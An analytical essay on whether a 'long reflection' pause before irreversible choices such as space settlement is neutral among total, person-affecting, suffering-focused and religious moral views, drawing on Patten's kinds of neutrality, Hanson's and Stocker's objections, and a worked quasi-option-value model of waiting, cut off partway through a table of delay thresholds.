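# Whether pausing irreversible choices for reflection favours some moral views over others

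## How a pause for reflection could take sides among moral views

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting from centuries to a million years, in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, would work out what is valuable before making permanent choices such as settling other star systems. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and MacAskill presents it as a goal that people with very different values can share. Critics answer that waiting is far worse according to some moral views than others, and that the argument for waiting relies on premises that only some people accept. If they are right, the long reflection would favour some moral views even though it is meant to leave the moral question open.

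MacAskill explained the reasoning behind the proposal in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018). Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, on the ground that some people could not have good things in life without it. MacAskill infers that people alive now probably hold equally bad beliefs without noticing. An irreversible choice, meaning one that is impossible or extremely hard to undo, could entrench those beliefs through lock-in, a state in which one set of values or institutions becomes practically permanent. MacAskill would therefore have society commit only to what looks good on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge, more empathy and more time to think.

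A reflection-first plan puts off irreversible choices until people have deliberated, and the long reflection is one example. A recent defence, *For A Deep Reflection*, calls the core idea of thinking well before making decisions of cosmic significance "very modest and even a bit trivial". MacAskill concedes in the interview that a moral philosopher who declares moral philosophy incredibly important may look self-serving. The reply is that the conclusion follows if one takes moral uncertainty seriously and thinks moral philosophy can make at least some progress, so anyone who dislikes it has to give up one of those premises. That is a good answer to opponents who share the premises, but the people most likely to complain that the plan is unfair are those who don't.

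### What "neutral" could mean

Political philosophers have argued since the 1970s over the similar question of whether a state may take sides between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* traces the liberal answer, that it may not, to religious toleration. Governments first stayed out of disputes between churches, and some liberals later extended the rule to moral disputes. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political theorist Alan Patten distinguished several meanings of "neutral", three of which matter for a pause.

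People breach neutrality of aim when they adopt a policy in order to make one way of life more or less successful. Suppose a town council puts a surcharge on lacrosse tickets because it needs money and knows that lacrosse fans will pay. The surcharge seems unfair, as Patten notes, but it doesn't breach neutrality of aim, because the council has nothing against lacrosse. The same surcharge would breach it if the council wanted to drive the game out of town.

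Neutrality of effect concerns what happens, whatever anyone intended. Patten imagines a local authority opening a public field, previously closed to team sports, to any group that signs up. Many people want to play softball, and they get their games. Too few want cricket to make up a match, so the new rule does almost nothing for them. Patten counts a way of life as more successful if it has more adherents or if they find it easier to pursue. The cricketers fall behind the softball players on the second measure.

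Neutrality of justification concerns the reasons behind a policy. Patten's version rules out reasons that rest on a judgement about the worth of a particular way of life. A broader version is more useful for a worldwide pause, namely that the case for the pause should not rely on premises that only some moral views accept. Liberal Currents gives the example of a ban on pork, which would be neutral between Jews and Muslims because both religions forbid it. If the government justified the ban by saying that God forbids pork, Jews and Muslims could accept that reason, but an atheist pig farmer could not. A policy is therefore neutral only between a particular set of people, and it can stop being neutral when that set grows.

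A pause for reflection could have rules that treat moral views even-handedly and still be justified by a contested argument. Gerald Gaus's *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* discusses a similar case, the philosopher Charles Larmore's reading of John Stuart Mill. On that reading, Mill's principles of liberty treat competing ways of life alike, but Mill defends them by appealing to the value of individuality, which many people dispute.

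Unequal effects are easy to find, but they prove less than one might think. Patten points out that hardly any policy would pass a strict test of neutral effect. Basic liberties, for example, make dull and unpopular ways of life harder to sustain because people are free to leave, and liberals do not feel they owe anyone compensation for that. Patten prefers to ask whether a policy is equally accommodating. The open field meets this standard because it gives softball and cricket players identical rights. A defender of the long reflection can likewise argue that everyone waits under the same rule. That argument may not satisfy the cricket players, and it will satisfy people for whom waiting is ruinous even less.

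Nobody owes neutrality to every view, either. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* explains that a principle of neutrality cannot require neutrality about all values, because it rests on values of its own, such as equality or autonomy. Patten excludes outlooks hostile to other people's freedom to run their own lives. Any pause would disadvantage a movement that hopes to settle the future by conquest, and few would object to the plan on those grounds. It is harder to decide whether a pause is fair to people who would lose from it but threaten nobody.

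### Four ways to lose from a pause

The most obvious loss from a pause is the value forgone while it lasts. Moral views differ on what is valuable, so the size of this loss depends on the view. A thousand-year pause can be negligible on one view and catastrophic on another.

A view can also lose supporters while people reflect, and whether that is unfair depends on how it happens. Critics of state neutrality, whose case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out, stress that people can revise their ideals in response to evidence and argument, so respecting people does not require protecting all their views. By that standard, a doctrine that loses followers to better arguments has not been treated unfairly. The economist Robin Hanson fears that the pause itself would shape people's views. In passages quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long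 Reflection*, a 2021 forum discussion, Hanson argues that preventing practically irreversible change for centuries would take something like a world government, and that people living under it would come to see a static world of debate as proper and even ideal. If a small group could veto the end of the pause, it might never end. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, adds that limits on physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. Both arguments are conjectures about a society nobody has seen. One participant in the forum discussion replied to Hanson that most of human history was very static, so people seem well adapted to it. If so, a static world may be easier to bear than some expect, but this also strengthens Hanson's fear that people would come to favour it.

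A debate about the future may overlook those who cannot argue for themselves. MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating for ten thousand years. In an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, the philosophers Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding note that some victims of severe suffering can neither judge nor consent to their condition, because their species cannot form such thoughts or because their distress is too great. The debate would consider these victims only if someone else raised their case.

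Other people reject the plan's premises, so improving its rules will not help them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill gives the example of philosophers in the continental European tradition, many of whom would say that morality consists in judgement about particular cases and that modelling it with tools borrowed from economics is a mistake from the start. Lukas Gloor, a writer on the ethics of reflection, runs into the same difficulty in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. Gloor imagines an ideal setting for moral thought, with a superintelligent adviser programmed to be neutral about values, but adds that the adviser must start with some specific method because nobody can do philosophy without one.

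Someone can design a pause with neutral aims and still produce all four of these losses, so MacAskill's evident good faith does not settle whether a pause would favour some moral views over others.

### The moral views at stake

On the total view, the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, counting everyone who will ever live. Adding happy people therefore improves a world, as does making existing people happier. Because the future could hold trillions upon trillions of people, someone who holds this view has an enormous stake both in getting permanent choices right and in not wasting time. MacAskill, who thinks philosophers underrate the arguments for the total view, says in the interview that even people who find it not very plausible should concentrate on the very long run, because so much is at stake if it is true. This reasoning tends to give the most influence to whichever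 view involves the largest numbers, so people whose views involve smaller numbers may question whether it is a neutral way to handle uncertainty.

They include people with a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for particular people, usually those who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, the trillions of happy people who might never be born do not add to the good, so a smaller or later future is no loss in itself. Delay can still do great harm. A participant in the discussion of Hanson's argument imagined a society that pays for research into Alzheimer's disease but forbids any treatment that would extend life beyond 120 years until it has decided whether it wants ageless people, even if that takes millennia. The participant meant only that no society would keep to such a rule. On a person-affecting view, the rule is also morally wrong, or close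 to it, because people who would have taken the treatment die waiting for a decision that benefits others. This objection is weaker on versions of the view that give full weight to everyone who will exist anyway, since they also count some of the later beneficiaries.

Suffering-focused views give priority to reducing suffering, especially severe suffering. Knutsson and Vinding include negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering, as well as people who also value happiness but rank it lower, and others who accept rights or absolute prohibitions. Their central argument is that relieving suffering is more urgent than adding pleasure, since leaving a contented person without some extra pleasure seems unproblematic, while leaving someone in agony is a grave failure. They also see nothing wrong with empty space and no reason to fill it, whereas the total view treats it as a vast unused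 opportunity. A person who agrees with them loses nothing when settlement of the stars is delayed, and may be glad of the delay if settlement would bring s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far. But the same person loses a great deal if severe suffering on Earth continues during the debate. MacAskill has allowed for this to some degree. In a 2018 podcast, excerpted at length in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill suggests that society may have fixed poverty and other particularly bad problems before it reaches the pause, but says only "maybe", a qualification that matters a great deal to a suffering-focused critic.

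Some people hold that the moral answer is already known. Many are religious, such as Catholic integralists, who want Catholicism to be the religion of the state, but a convinced utilitarian of the total or negative kind may be just as certain. For such people, a long inquiry delays what is right and gives everyone else time to be talked out of it. They may regard what its organisers call learning as corruption. The forum comment *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* bets that Catholicism is false and, less confidently, that hedonic utilitarianism (on which only pleasure and pain matter in themselves) is false too. It favours investigating the question so that nobody has to act on such bets. This is a reasonable argument for investigating, but a Catholic reader will notice that the person making it expects the investigation to go against the Church.

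### Compared with what?

Patten defines neutral effect "relative to an appropriate baseline". In the field example, the baseline is easy to identify because the field was closed before. The right baseline for a pause is far from obvious, because no one knows what would happen without one, and whatever did happen would also favour somebody.

One candidate is a future without any plan. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay on what should follow the arrival of AI far more capable than people, MacAskill warns that without a positive vision humanity may get whatever market and geopolitical dynamics produce. Such a future would hardly be neutral, since it would suit those who happened to hold money and power when the permanent choices came up, along with any values that spread well under competition.

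The participants in the discussion of Hanson's argument disagreed about this baseline. One expected humanity to bumble along as it always has, and thought grand schemes to redesign society extremely dangerous. Another replied that bumbling along is unrealistic, and that the likely alternatives to a pause are extinction or some kind of dystopia. Hanson has described in detail a possible future economy of computer-emulated human brains, and preferred that world, even unconstrained, to a reflection that never ended. Some of the others thought that world would contain very little that people value, but Hanson answered that it would probably contain more of what Hanson values than the present world does. The disagreement about whether much would be lost by pausing therefore became, in part, a disagreement about values, which the pause is supposed to leave open.

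A negotiated division is another possible baseline. In the podcast that MichaelA excerpts, MacAskill considers splitting the universe equally among the ten billion or so people alive, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. MacAskill thinks this would turn out pretty well, but worries that if there is a correct answer about what is valuable, many owners might miss it. That worry has little force for someone already sure of the answer, who would find a thousand galaxies now a much better offer than a place in a debate that could last longer than recorded history.

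*Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the main online forum of the effective altruism movement, includes an objection from critics that humanity can hardly make itself safe from catastrophe without large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds. These are among the questions that the reflection was meant to consider. If the critics are right, some moral views will have gained or lost ground before the reflection begins.

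Whether a pause favours a particular moral view can depend on what it is compared with. A suffering-focused critic may prefer a pause to a rapid and careless expansion into space, because the pause may prevent the outcome they fear most. But the same critic may find the pause worse than ending the worst suffering on Earth before stopping to reflect, since the pause may allow centuries of preventable agony.

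## The long reflection proposed by MacAskill and Ord

MacAskill and Ord have described the long reflection several times since 2018, and the versions differ in how long people would wait and what they would give up meanwhile. A few centuries without starships would burden far fewer people than a million years without lasting change of any kind, so how fair the plan is depends partly on the version.

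### The proposal from 2018 to 2022

In a January 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggested that the long reflection could last tens of thousands of years, during which humanity, by then far more intelligent and technically capable than today, would avoid building civilisation to any one plan. That September, in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, he said, "Perhaps it's a period of a million years or something."

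In the September interview, MacAskill also considered a world in which obedient AI systems already ran the economy. He said that ordering them to find out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do", because it would close off other options, though he is sympathetic to the idea that there are moral truths to find. AI systems could instead supply arguments, and perhaps new experiences that bear on moral questions, while people still made the judgements or handed them over only gradually.

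The idea then entered academic philosophy, but only as a question. In *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves and colleagues (2019) asked whether a long reflection would be warranted before a decision such as spreading to the stars, and how anyone would implement it. In that passage, which MichaelA quotes, they cite only MacAskill's January interview and Lewis's informal paper *The not so long reflection* (2018).

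Ord gave the proposal a clearer structure in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. Humanity would first reach existential security, then reflect, then work to achieve its potential. *What is existential security* quotes a definition of existential security as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". Keeping the risk low is the harder part, because small risks accumulate. If the chance of catastrophe were one in ten thousand each year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a 10,000-year reflection and almost no chance of surviving a million-year one. The longer versions of the plan therefore need a much safer world before they begin.

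Ord guesses in an endnote that the long reflection would last "centuries (or more)". *Reading List Preview* (2022) reproduces the endnote and Ord's account of how the reflection should end. Ord hopes it will produce a final answer about the best future for humanity. That answer might be the moral truth, if there is one, or else whatever people would converge on under ideal reflection. If they did not converge, they would look for the future that best reconciled the remaining views, perhaps through deals that divided up the galaxies.

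MacAskill returned to the long reflection in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the book Larks had in mind when warning of stagnation. In the book, "long" refers to how much time the question would be worth, and MacAskill treats the long reflection as an ideal to approximate, since anything quite like it is unlikely to happen. He expressed similar doubts in the Future of Life Institute interview. He thought chance, economics and technology had done a great deal to shape history, and mentioned the eradication of smallpox as a rare case of the cooperation needed.

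More recently, some people have questioned whether reflection would be a separate stage. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, quotes the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that it could continue into the deep future, as people took up new and perhaps local questions. Aldred finds it plausible that humanity should start expanding before the reflection is over. People with the total view would lose much less under this version, but it would do less to reassure anyone who fears what settlement might bring.

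### What would have to wait

Ord's test is whether an action "could plausibly lock in substantial aspects" of humanity's future. *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (Hanson 2021) quotes Ord at length, and Ord's examples in those passages include improving human biology by genetic means and giving people the freedom to adopt a great variety of new biological forms. Before each such step, people should be reasonably confident about the broad shape of what they are aiming at. Because the test applies to each action separately and does not require certainty, people might permit one technology long before another.

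Besides knowledge, empathy and time to think, MacAskill would let intelligence and cooperation go on improving. Improving intelligence could conflict with Ord's proposal, because his examples of what should wait include genetic improvement. Education or advice from AI could make people wiser without changing their biology. But MacAskill imagines "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", and a society that wanted that much might well turn to genetics. Someone would have to decide whether genetic enhancement is an aid to reflection or one of the choices people should be reflecting on. That decision would matter a great deal to transhumanists, who want people to be free to redesign their bodies, and to religious conservatives who think human nature should be left alone.

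Empathy may not be neutral either. It makes other people's suffering vivid, so a more empathetic society would probably move somewhat towards suffering-focused ethics. MacAskill could answer that people who understand suffering better are better informed, but someone who believes that justice sometimes requires hardness would be less sure of this.

*The Long (Self-)Correction*, a later essay, is more pessimistic about the people who would do the reflecting. It describes humans as lacking a workable moral framework, bad at philosophy and unaware of how bad they are, so they need a long process of repair that may not succeed. If that is right, extra time will not be enough. But any programme for repairing people's judgement needs a standard of good judgement, and a utilitarian and a Confucian may not agree on one.

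### Why people who disagree might support it

MacAskill was looking for a "convergent goal", the 80,000 Hours interview's term for something that people with different values could all support and therefore coordinate on. Part of the appeal is that the reflection seems to take little time relative to civilisation's possible future. MacAskill compares it with choosing a career, where it is sensible to think about one's values before committing. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested "at least a few minutes", and MacAskill replied that the equivalent for a civilisation that might last billions of years is tens of thousands of years.

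The arithmetic is roughly right. Ten thousand years out of five billion is about the same fraction as ten minutes out of a career of 80,000 working hours. A million years would be 16 hours, or two working days. In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill also mentions the hundred trillion years before the stars burn out. On that scale, a million-year reflection equals about three seconds of a career.

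A person who spends ten minutes choosing a career gets to have that career, but over 10,000 years some 400 generations would do the thinking, and almost none of them would see the result unless people lived far longer than they do now. Ord deliberately takes "humanity's point of view", treating humanity as one agent. This helps in judging how much is at stake for the species, but it obscures the fact that what amounts to a few minutes for humanity is a whole lifetime for each of its members. That matters a lot on a person-affecting view, but hardly at all on the total view if the later gains are large enough.

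The analogy also assumes that choosing well is much better than choosing adequately, so someone who thinks that a very good future is good enough has far less reason to wait. In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill calls the best possible universe "astronomically better" than others that would still be extremely good, and thinks that even similar moral views could diverge once technology removes the usual limits. Utilitarians who want to satisfy preferences and utilitarians who want to produce pleasant experiences recommend much the same things today, but they might fill the universe with quite different things.

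People who disagree may also accept the plan because each expects to win the argument. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and that if they failed to converge, they would start to doubt that there was one. A utilitarian and a Catholic can both expect the reflection to prove them right, but it cannot vindicate both. Their agreement to reflect would be sincere, but it might still break down after a few centuries, once it became clear which way the debate was going.

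MacAskill suggests a compromise for people whose views do not prevail. If disagreements could not be resolved, one part of civilisation might pursue art and flourishing while other parts pursued pure bliss, since, as he puts it, "the universe is a big place." This should satisfy people who mainly want room for their own way of life, but it does much less for people who care about what happens in everyone else's share. Someone with a suffering-focused view would hardly be content with peaceful galaxies of their own if others were free to fill theirs with misery.

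People who are pleased with the moral progress of the last few centuries could also lose some of it in a long reflection. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a long reflection would be dangerous if that progress had been luck, since another thousand years might undo it. MacAskill counts the abolition of slavery, feminism and democracy as huge gains that people could have missed, but he answered that moral progress is not in general a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe. This is only partly reassuring, because not all of those forces push people towards the truth.

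### Stocker's and Hanson's objections

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could reach such a period, keep it going or learn much from it, which makes the plan look "impossible and pointless". In the excerpts Hanson quotes, Stocker argues that removing the great risks would require radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or a single dominant power. Many people would have to sacrifice short-term gains throughout the pause, and Stocker expects that only authoritarian institutions could make them do so.

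The objection that the long reflection is impossible weakens the proposal only a little, since MacAskill also thinks it very unlikely and recommends it as something to aim at. The objection that it would be pointless is more interesting. Stocker doubts that anyone could solve moral philosophy "in a vacuum", and on some views of ethics that is obviously right. People who think we learn what is good by raising children, keeping religious vows or trying out new kinds of community will not expect much from a society that has stopped trying new things. They would enter the debate without the sort of evidence they trust, a disadvantage that a philosopher who works mainly from thought experiments would not share.

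Hanson's objection, published in October 2021, begins with the ordinary changes that come from many small choices. These choices are correlated across people and over time, and within a few decades they can add up to something that society could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Hanson gives no example, but the car is a good one. No household did anything irreversible by buying a car. After fifty years of such purchases, though, people had built homes, shops and workplaces where only drivers could easily reach them, and getting rid of cars would have meant rebuilding cities. Changes in family size, language and religious practice can build up the same way.

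Hanson expects the pause to need a world government, because preventing every hard-to-reverse change for centuries would require controlling much of what people do each day, whereas preventing nuclear war would not. Ord also fears such a government, warning in *The Precipice* that a world with a single point of control could fall into global totalitarianism or permanently lock in bad values. He would prefer the bare minimum of binding international rules, but he offers those rules as a way to achieve existential security, and Hanson argues that the reflection afterwards would need far more.

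### If the pause never ended

Hanson fears that people would grow to like the pause, and that a few of them could then block the consensus needed to end it. Stocker had asked a similar question about a successful 10,000-year project of collective philosophy, "why would we ever want to stop?" This has not been tested, but people tend to grow attached to the arrangements they were brought up in, and such a project would span about 400 generations.

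In Ord's version, reconciling the remaining moral views would be enough, even without a consensus about values. But reconciling them would mean bargaining, and the side that can wait longer usually does better. People who like the pause can reject every offer and still be where they want to be, so people who lose something with each passing century have to keep offering them better terms. A pause could therefore favour patient moral views, even if it ended on schedule, by improving the final deal for the people who hold them.

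Waiting would be easiest for people who think humanity should stay on Earth, whether because they revere untouched worlds, dislike upheaval or fear that settling space would multiply suffering. Some might want the reflection to continue forever. Aristotle ranked contemplation as the highest human activity, and an Aristotelian could regard billions of people discussing the good as a desirable final state for humanity. A commenter on Hanson's post raises the less attractive possibility that the ideas best at spreading would take over, whatever their merits.

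On the total view, an unending pause would be close to the worst outcome, short of extinction or a future full of misery. People with a person-affecting view would object mainly if its rules denied them longer lives or better bodies. Those with a suffering-focused view might welcome space staying empty forever, but the pause could also make permanent any severe suffering that remained on Earth.

Society could fix an end date in advance, or agree on a default division of resources in case talks failed. Either would weaken the bargaining position of people who prefer to wait, but would also mean making one of the largest permanent decisions before the reflection had begun. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls a general form of this problem the lock-in paradox, in which people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop any one set of values from becoming permanent.

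### What counts as irreversible

One defender replied that the pause could be much less strict than Hanson had made it sound. Society could allow any number of changes that would be extremely hard to reverse, as long as it kept a core of truth-seeking guiding its long-term direction and banned changes that were irreversible even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on how many resources and how much coordination a reversal would take. If there is no limit on either, it isn't clear that anything short of total extinction is irreversible.

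Hanson is right that most cases are a matter of degree, but sending a probe to a distant galaxy is an exception, as extinction is. Because the universe is expanding and nothing travels faster than light, a fast enough probe would eventually be beyond the reach of anyone on Earth who wanted to call it back. A ban on launching such probes would rest on a physical limit, and enforcing it would be more like arms control than like managing the world's culture. Inspectors would have to watch everyone capable of a launch, which is intrusive, but Hanson concedes that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, and a ban on probes differs from that mainly in how long it would last. Hanson's argument is therefore strong against a pause on all lasting change but much weaker against a pause on leaving the solar system.

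But the narrower pause leaves out much of what Ord wanted to postpone. A ban on strictly irreversible choices would permit genetic changes, a worldwide religion or a dictatorship, because later generations could in principle undo them. Any of these could shape what those generations thought worth reflecting on. The core of truth-seeking is supposed to prevent that, but it would need enough power to overrule very popular changes for centuries, and with that much power it would begin to resemble the government Hanson describes.

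Where society draws the line also determines whom the pause burdens most. If it bans only what is physically impossible to reverse, the burden falls mainly on people who want to settle space soon. Transhumanists can start redesigning the body, and religious conservatives have to put up with the results. If it bans everything that would be very hard to undo, transhumanists must wait too, along with anyone hoping for a much longer life. There is also no neutral way to judge how hard something is to undo. An economist might consider a century of religious decline easy to reverse, since nobody would have to rebuild any cities, but a believer would count the people who had lived and died without God in the meantime.

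## An economic model of waiting before an irreversible choice

An obvious reply to complaints about what a long reflection would sacrifice is that a permanent mistake would be far worse than a delay. MacAskill relies on this reasoning when he compares the long reflection to spending a few minutes choosing a career. Environmental economists studied the same trade-off in the 1970s, when governments were deciding whether to dam valleys and fell old forests, and found a way to calculate how much delay is worth accepting. The calculation shows what someone has to believe for waiting to be the better choice, though not which moral view is right.

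### The value of leaving a valley wild

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Their example, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein retells it in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), was a redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to loggers. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests, and proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often. In both cases the planners don't know what the forest will be worth later, can't bring it back once it is gone, and may learn more if they wait. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis stresses that the chance of learning is needed as well as the other two conditions.

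It also matters that only one of the options is permanent. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give the example of the geysers in Yellowstone. Congress can protect the geysers this year and change its mind next year. If engineers tapped the hot water for electricity, the geysers would eventually stop, and no later law could restart them. They also describe a wild relative of maize that botanists found in a remote part of Mexico slated for development. Farmers must replant ordinary maize every year, but the wild plant grows back by itself, and a successful hybrid might save American farmers about $4 billion a year. Nobody could have included that sum in an estimate of the area's value before the discovery.

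Suppose a government can clear such a valley for farming now or in ten years. Clearing it now would earn $10 million over the first decade. After that, there is an even chance that the valley turns out to be ordinary, and the farmland is worth $60 million more than the wilderness. Otherwise, the valley turns out to contain a valuable plant, and having cleared it means a loss of $40 million.

Clearing the valley now has an expected value of 10 + 30 − 20 = 20. If the planner expects to learn nothing by waiting, waiting gives up the first 10 and leaves the odds unchanged, so it is worth only 30 − 20 = 10. On that comparison, the government should clear the valley now. But if botanists are going to survey the valley during the decade, the planner can wait for the results and clear it only if it is ordinary. Waiting is then worth half of 60, or 30, so the government should wait.

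Quasi-option value is the extra expected value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before making it. Here it is the difference between the two values of waiting, 30 − 10 = 20. The economist Michael Hanemann analysed this concept in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989). To state the general rule, let p be the chance that the valley is ordinary, G the later gain from clearing it if it is ordinary, L the later loss from clearing it if it isn't, and d what the government forgoes by waiting.

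- Clearing now is worth d + pG − (1 − p)L.
- Waiting, with a survey, is worth pG, because the planner avoids the loss.
- Waiting, without a survey, is worth pG − (1 − p)L, or zero if that sum is negative, since the planner would then never clear the valley.

If clearing looks worthwhile before the survey, subtracting the third line from the second gives a quasi-option value of (1 − p)L, the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause. The possible gain G does not appear because a planner who waits can still collect it. If clearing does not look worthwhile before the survey, the quasi-option value is pG, because the survey might show that clearing is worthwhile after all. Comparing the first two lines shows that the planner should wait if d is less than (1 − p)L.

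A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. If clearing the valley earned 25 in the first decade instead of 10, clearing it now would be worth 35 and waiting would still be worth 30, even though the quasi-option value would still be 20. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had confused the value of learning with the net benefit of preservation. They quoted Arrow and Fisher's original warning that an action may be right even if it is irreversible.

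The confusion persists partly because economists use "option value" for more than one thing. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Option value* explains a rival measure with an example from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for $200 now, and from next year they will sell for either $300 or $100, with equal odds. At 10 per cent interest, building the factory now has an expected value of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773 in expectation, so the option to wait is worth about $173. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that this measure is the net value of waiting given that one will learn, and that it is positive only when waiting is the better choice. Quasi-option value is the value of learning given that one has waited. Someone who defends a pause by saying that it preserves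 option value, but means quasi-option value, has not yet shown that pausing is better than acting now.

### Two moral views and one permanent project

The same calculation works if people hope to discover a moral truth. Suppose they could launch a permanent project, such as sending probes to fill other galaxies with happy people. The project is worth +100 if view A is right and −100 if view B is right, perhaps because some of those galaxies would contain terrible suffering. One person has a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B.

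For this person, committing now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. If they wait until they know which view is right, they will launch the project only if A is right, so waiting has an expected value of 60 minus the delay cost d. Waiting is therefore better if d is below 40. This threshold is again (1 − p)L, the 0.4 chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss of 100.

But the pause may not reveal which view is right. Let r be the chance that it does, and suppose that otherwise they go ahead on the original odds. Waiting is then worth 60r + 20(1 − r) − d, or 20 + 40r − d, so it is better than acting now if d is below 40r. If r is one in four, the threshold is 10. With d at 15, waiting is better for people sure to learn the answer but not for people with a one-in-four chance of learning it.

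Extending the pause needs its own justification. If another century of debate would raise the total chance of learning by one percentage point, it would add 0.4 to the value of waiting, so it is worthwhile only if the loss from the extra delay is smaller than that. Someone could therefore reasonably support the first three centuries of a long reflection and oppose the fourth.

Reflection could also produce a wrong answer that everyone trusts. Suppose the pause always ends in a verdict that society obeys, and the verdict is right 70 per cent of the time whichever view is true. Before subtracting the delay cost, such a pause is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 40 = 30, the same as one with a one-in-four chance of certainty. If the verdict is right only 60 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 20 and the pause adds nothing, because this person was already 60 per cent confident in A. With any less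 accuracy, obeying the verdict would be worse than committing on the first day. This is why Larks's worry that a stagnant society would reason badly is important. A pause has to make people better at moral judgement than they were when it began, and more time doesn't guarantee that.

### Two assumptions behind the numbers

Writing +100 and −100 assumes that a unit of value on view A equals a unit on view B, but neither view fixes that exchange rate. If being wrong about B meant a loss of only 10, committing now would be worth 56, and the threshold for waiting, even with certain learning, would fall from 40 to 4. If the loss were 1,000, committing now would be worth −340, and nobody with these credences would commit. An advocate of B could produce the second result just by insisting that B's losses are ten times as serious, and an advocate of A could not refute this by arithmetic.

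Some people would reject a common scale. Sunstein distinguishes the economists' idea of irreversibility from one that comes from environmental ethics. When people call the loss of a species irreversible, they often mean that the species was unique and that they didn't value it in the way they value money. Sunstein adds that people still make trade-offs between such goods and don't treat a species as infinitely valuable. The calculation therefore still works to some extent, since one can rank choices without thinking that everything is valuable in the same way. But if somebody thinks that certain acts are forbidden whatever their consequences, −100 represents that view poorly, as would any other number.

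The other assumption concerns whose credences to use. The 0.6 is one undecided person's credence in A. A world in which 60 per cent of people are certain of A and 40 per cent are certain of B has the same average, but nobody in it would do this calculation. People certain of A see no chance of a mistake, so for them no loss from delay is worth accepting. People certain of B oppose the project both now and later, and would favour almost any pause that kept it from starting. Even for someone only 95 per cent confident in A, the threshold falls to 5r, which is 1.25 when the chance of learning is one in four, compared with 10 for the undecided person.

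Waiting is worthwhile in this model because of doubt, so only people with doubts can accept the model's justification for it. A defender can say that convinced people should be more doubtful, given how often confident people have been wrong. MacAskill says roughly this about Aristotle and slavery. This may well be true, but it is a claim about how much confidence moral arguments deserve, and many believers would dispute it.

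### Do mistakes cost more than delay?

In the worked example, waiting is better if d is less than 0.4 × r × 100, so a mistake has to be more than 1/(0.4r) times as bad as the delay. That threshold is 2.5 times if people are certain to learn, 10 times if they have a one-in-four chance of learning, and 250 times if the chance is one in a hundred. So "far more" might not be enough if people are unlikely to learn anything.

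Defenders of the long reflection can reply that the ratio is much larger than 250. If the project would last billions of years and the pause only thousands, a mistake might seem a million times as bad as the delay, and even a tiny chance of learning would justify waiting. This reply is good when delay only makes everything happen slightly later, but much weaker when d includes losses that the size of the later future doesn't make up for. On a person-affecting view, d includes the deaths of people who die waiting. On a suffering-focused view, it includes severe suffering that continues during the debate, and on the total view, it includes lives that the delay prevents. People who hold these views can agree on the length of a pause and the chance of learning, and still disagree about d by many orders of magnitude.

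One could try to handle this by also averaging d, the loss from delay, across the two views. Suppose delay loses 60 if A is right and nothing if B is right. The undecided person's expected loss from delay is then 0.6 × 60 = 36, just below the threshold of 40, so they should wait if the pause is certain to reveal which view is right. But if A is right, the pause destroys more than half of the project's value. A's supporters could reasonably call the pause a disaster for them, even if it was a sensible gamble for the undecided person.

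Delay may also reduce a project's value by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal odds. Waiting reveals which, but reduces both the cost and the return by the same percentage. Waiting is still better if the reduction is less than a third. If it is more, investing at once is better, despite the even chance of getting nothing back.

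The analysis so far leaves out the risk of a disaster during the pause. Suppose a disaster would prevent the project for good, leaving a value of zero, but the project would be safe from it once launched. The table shows the highest delay cost at which waiting is still the better choice.

| Chance of learning | No risk of disaster | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 34 | 22 |
| 50% | 20 | 16 | 8 |
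| 25% | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 10% | 4 | 1.6 | Waiting never wins |

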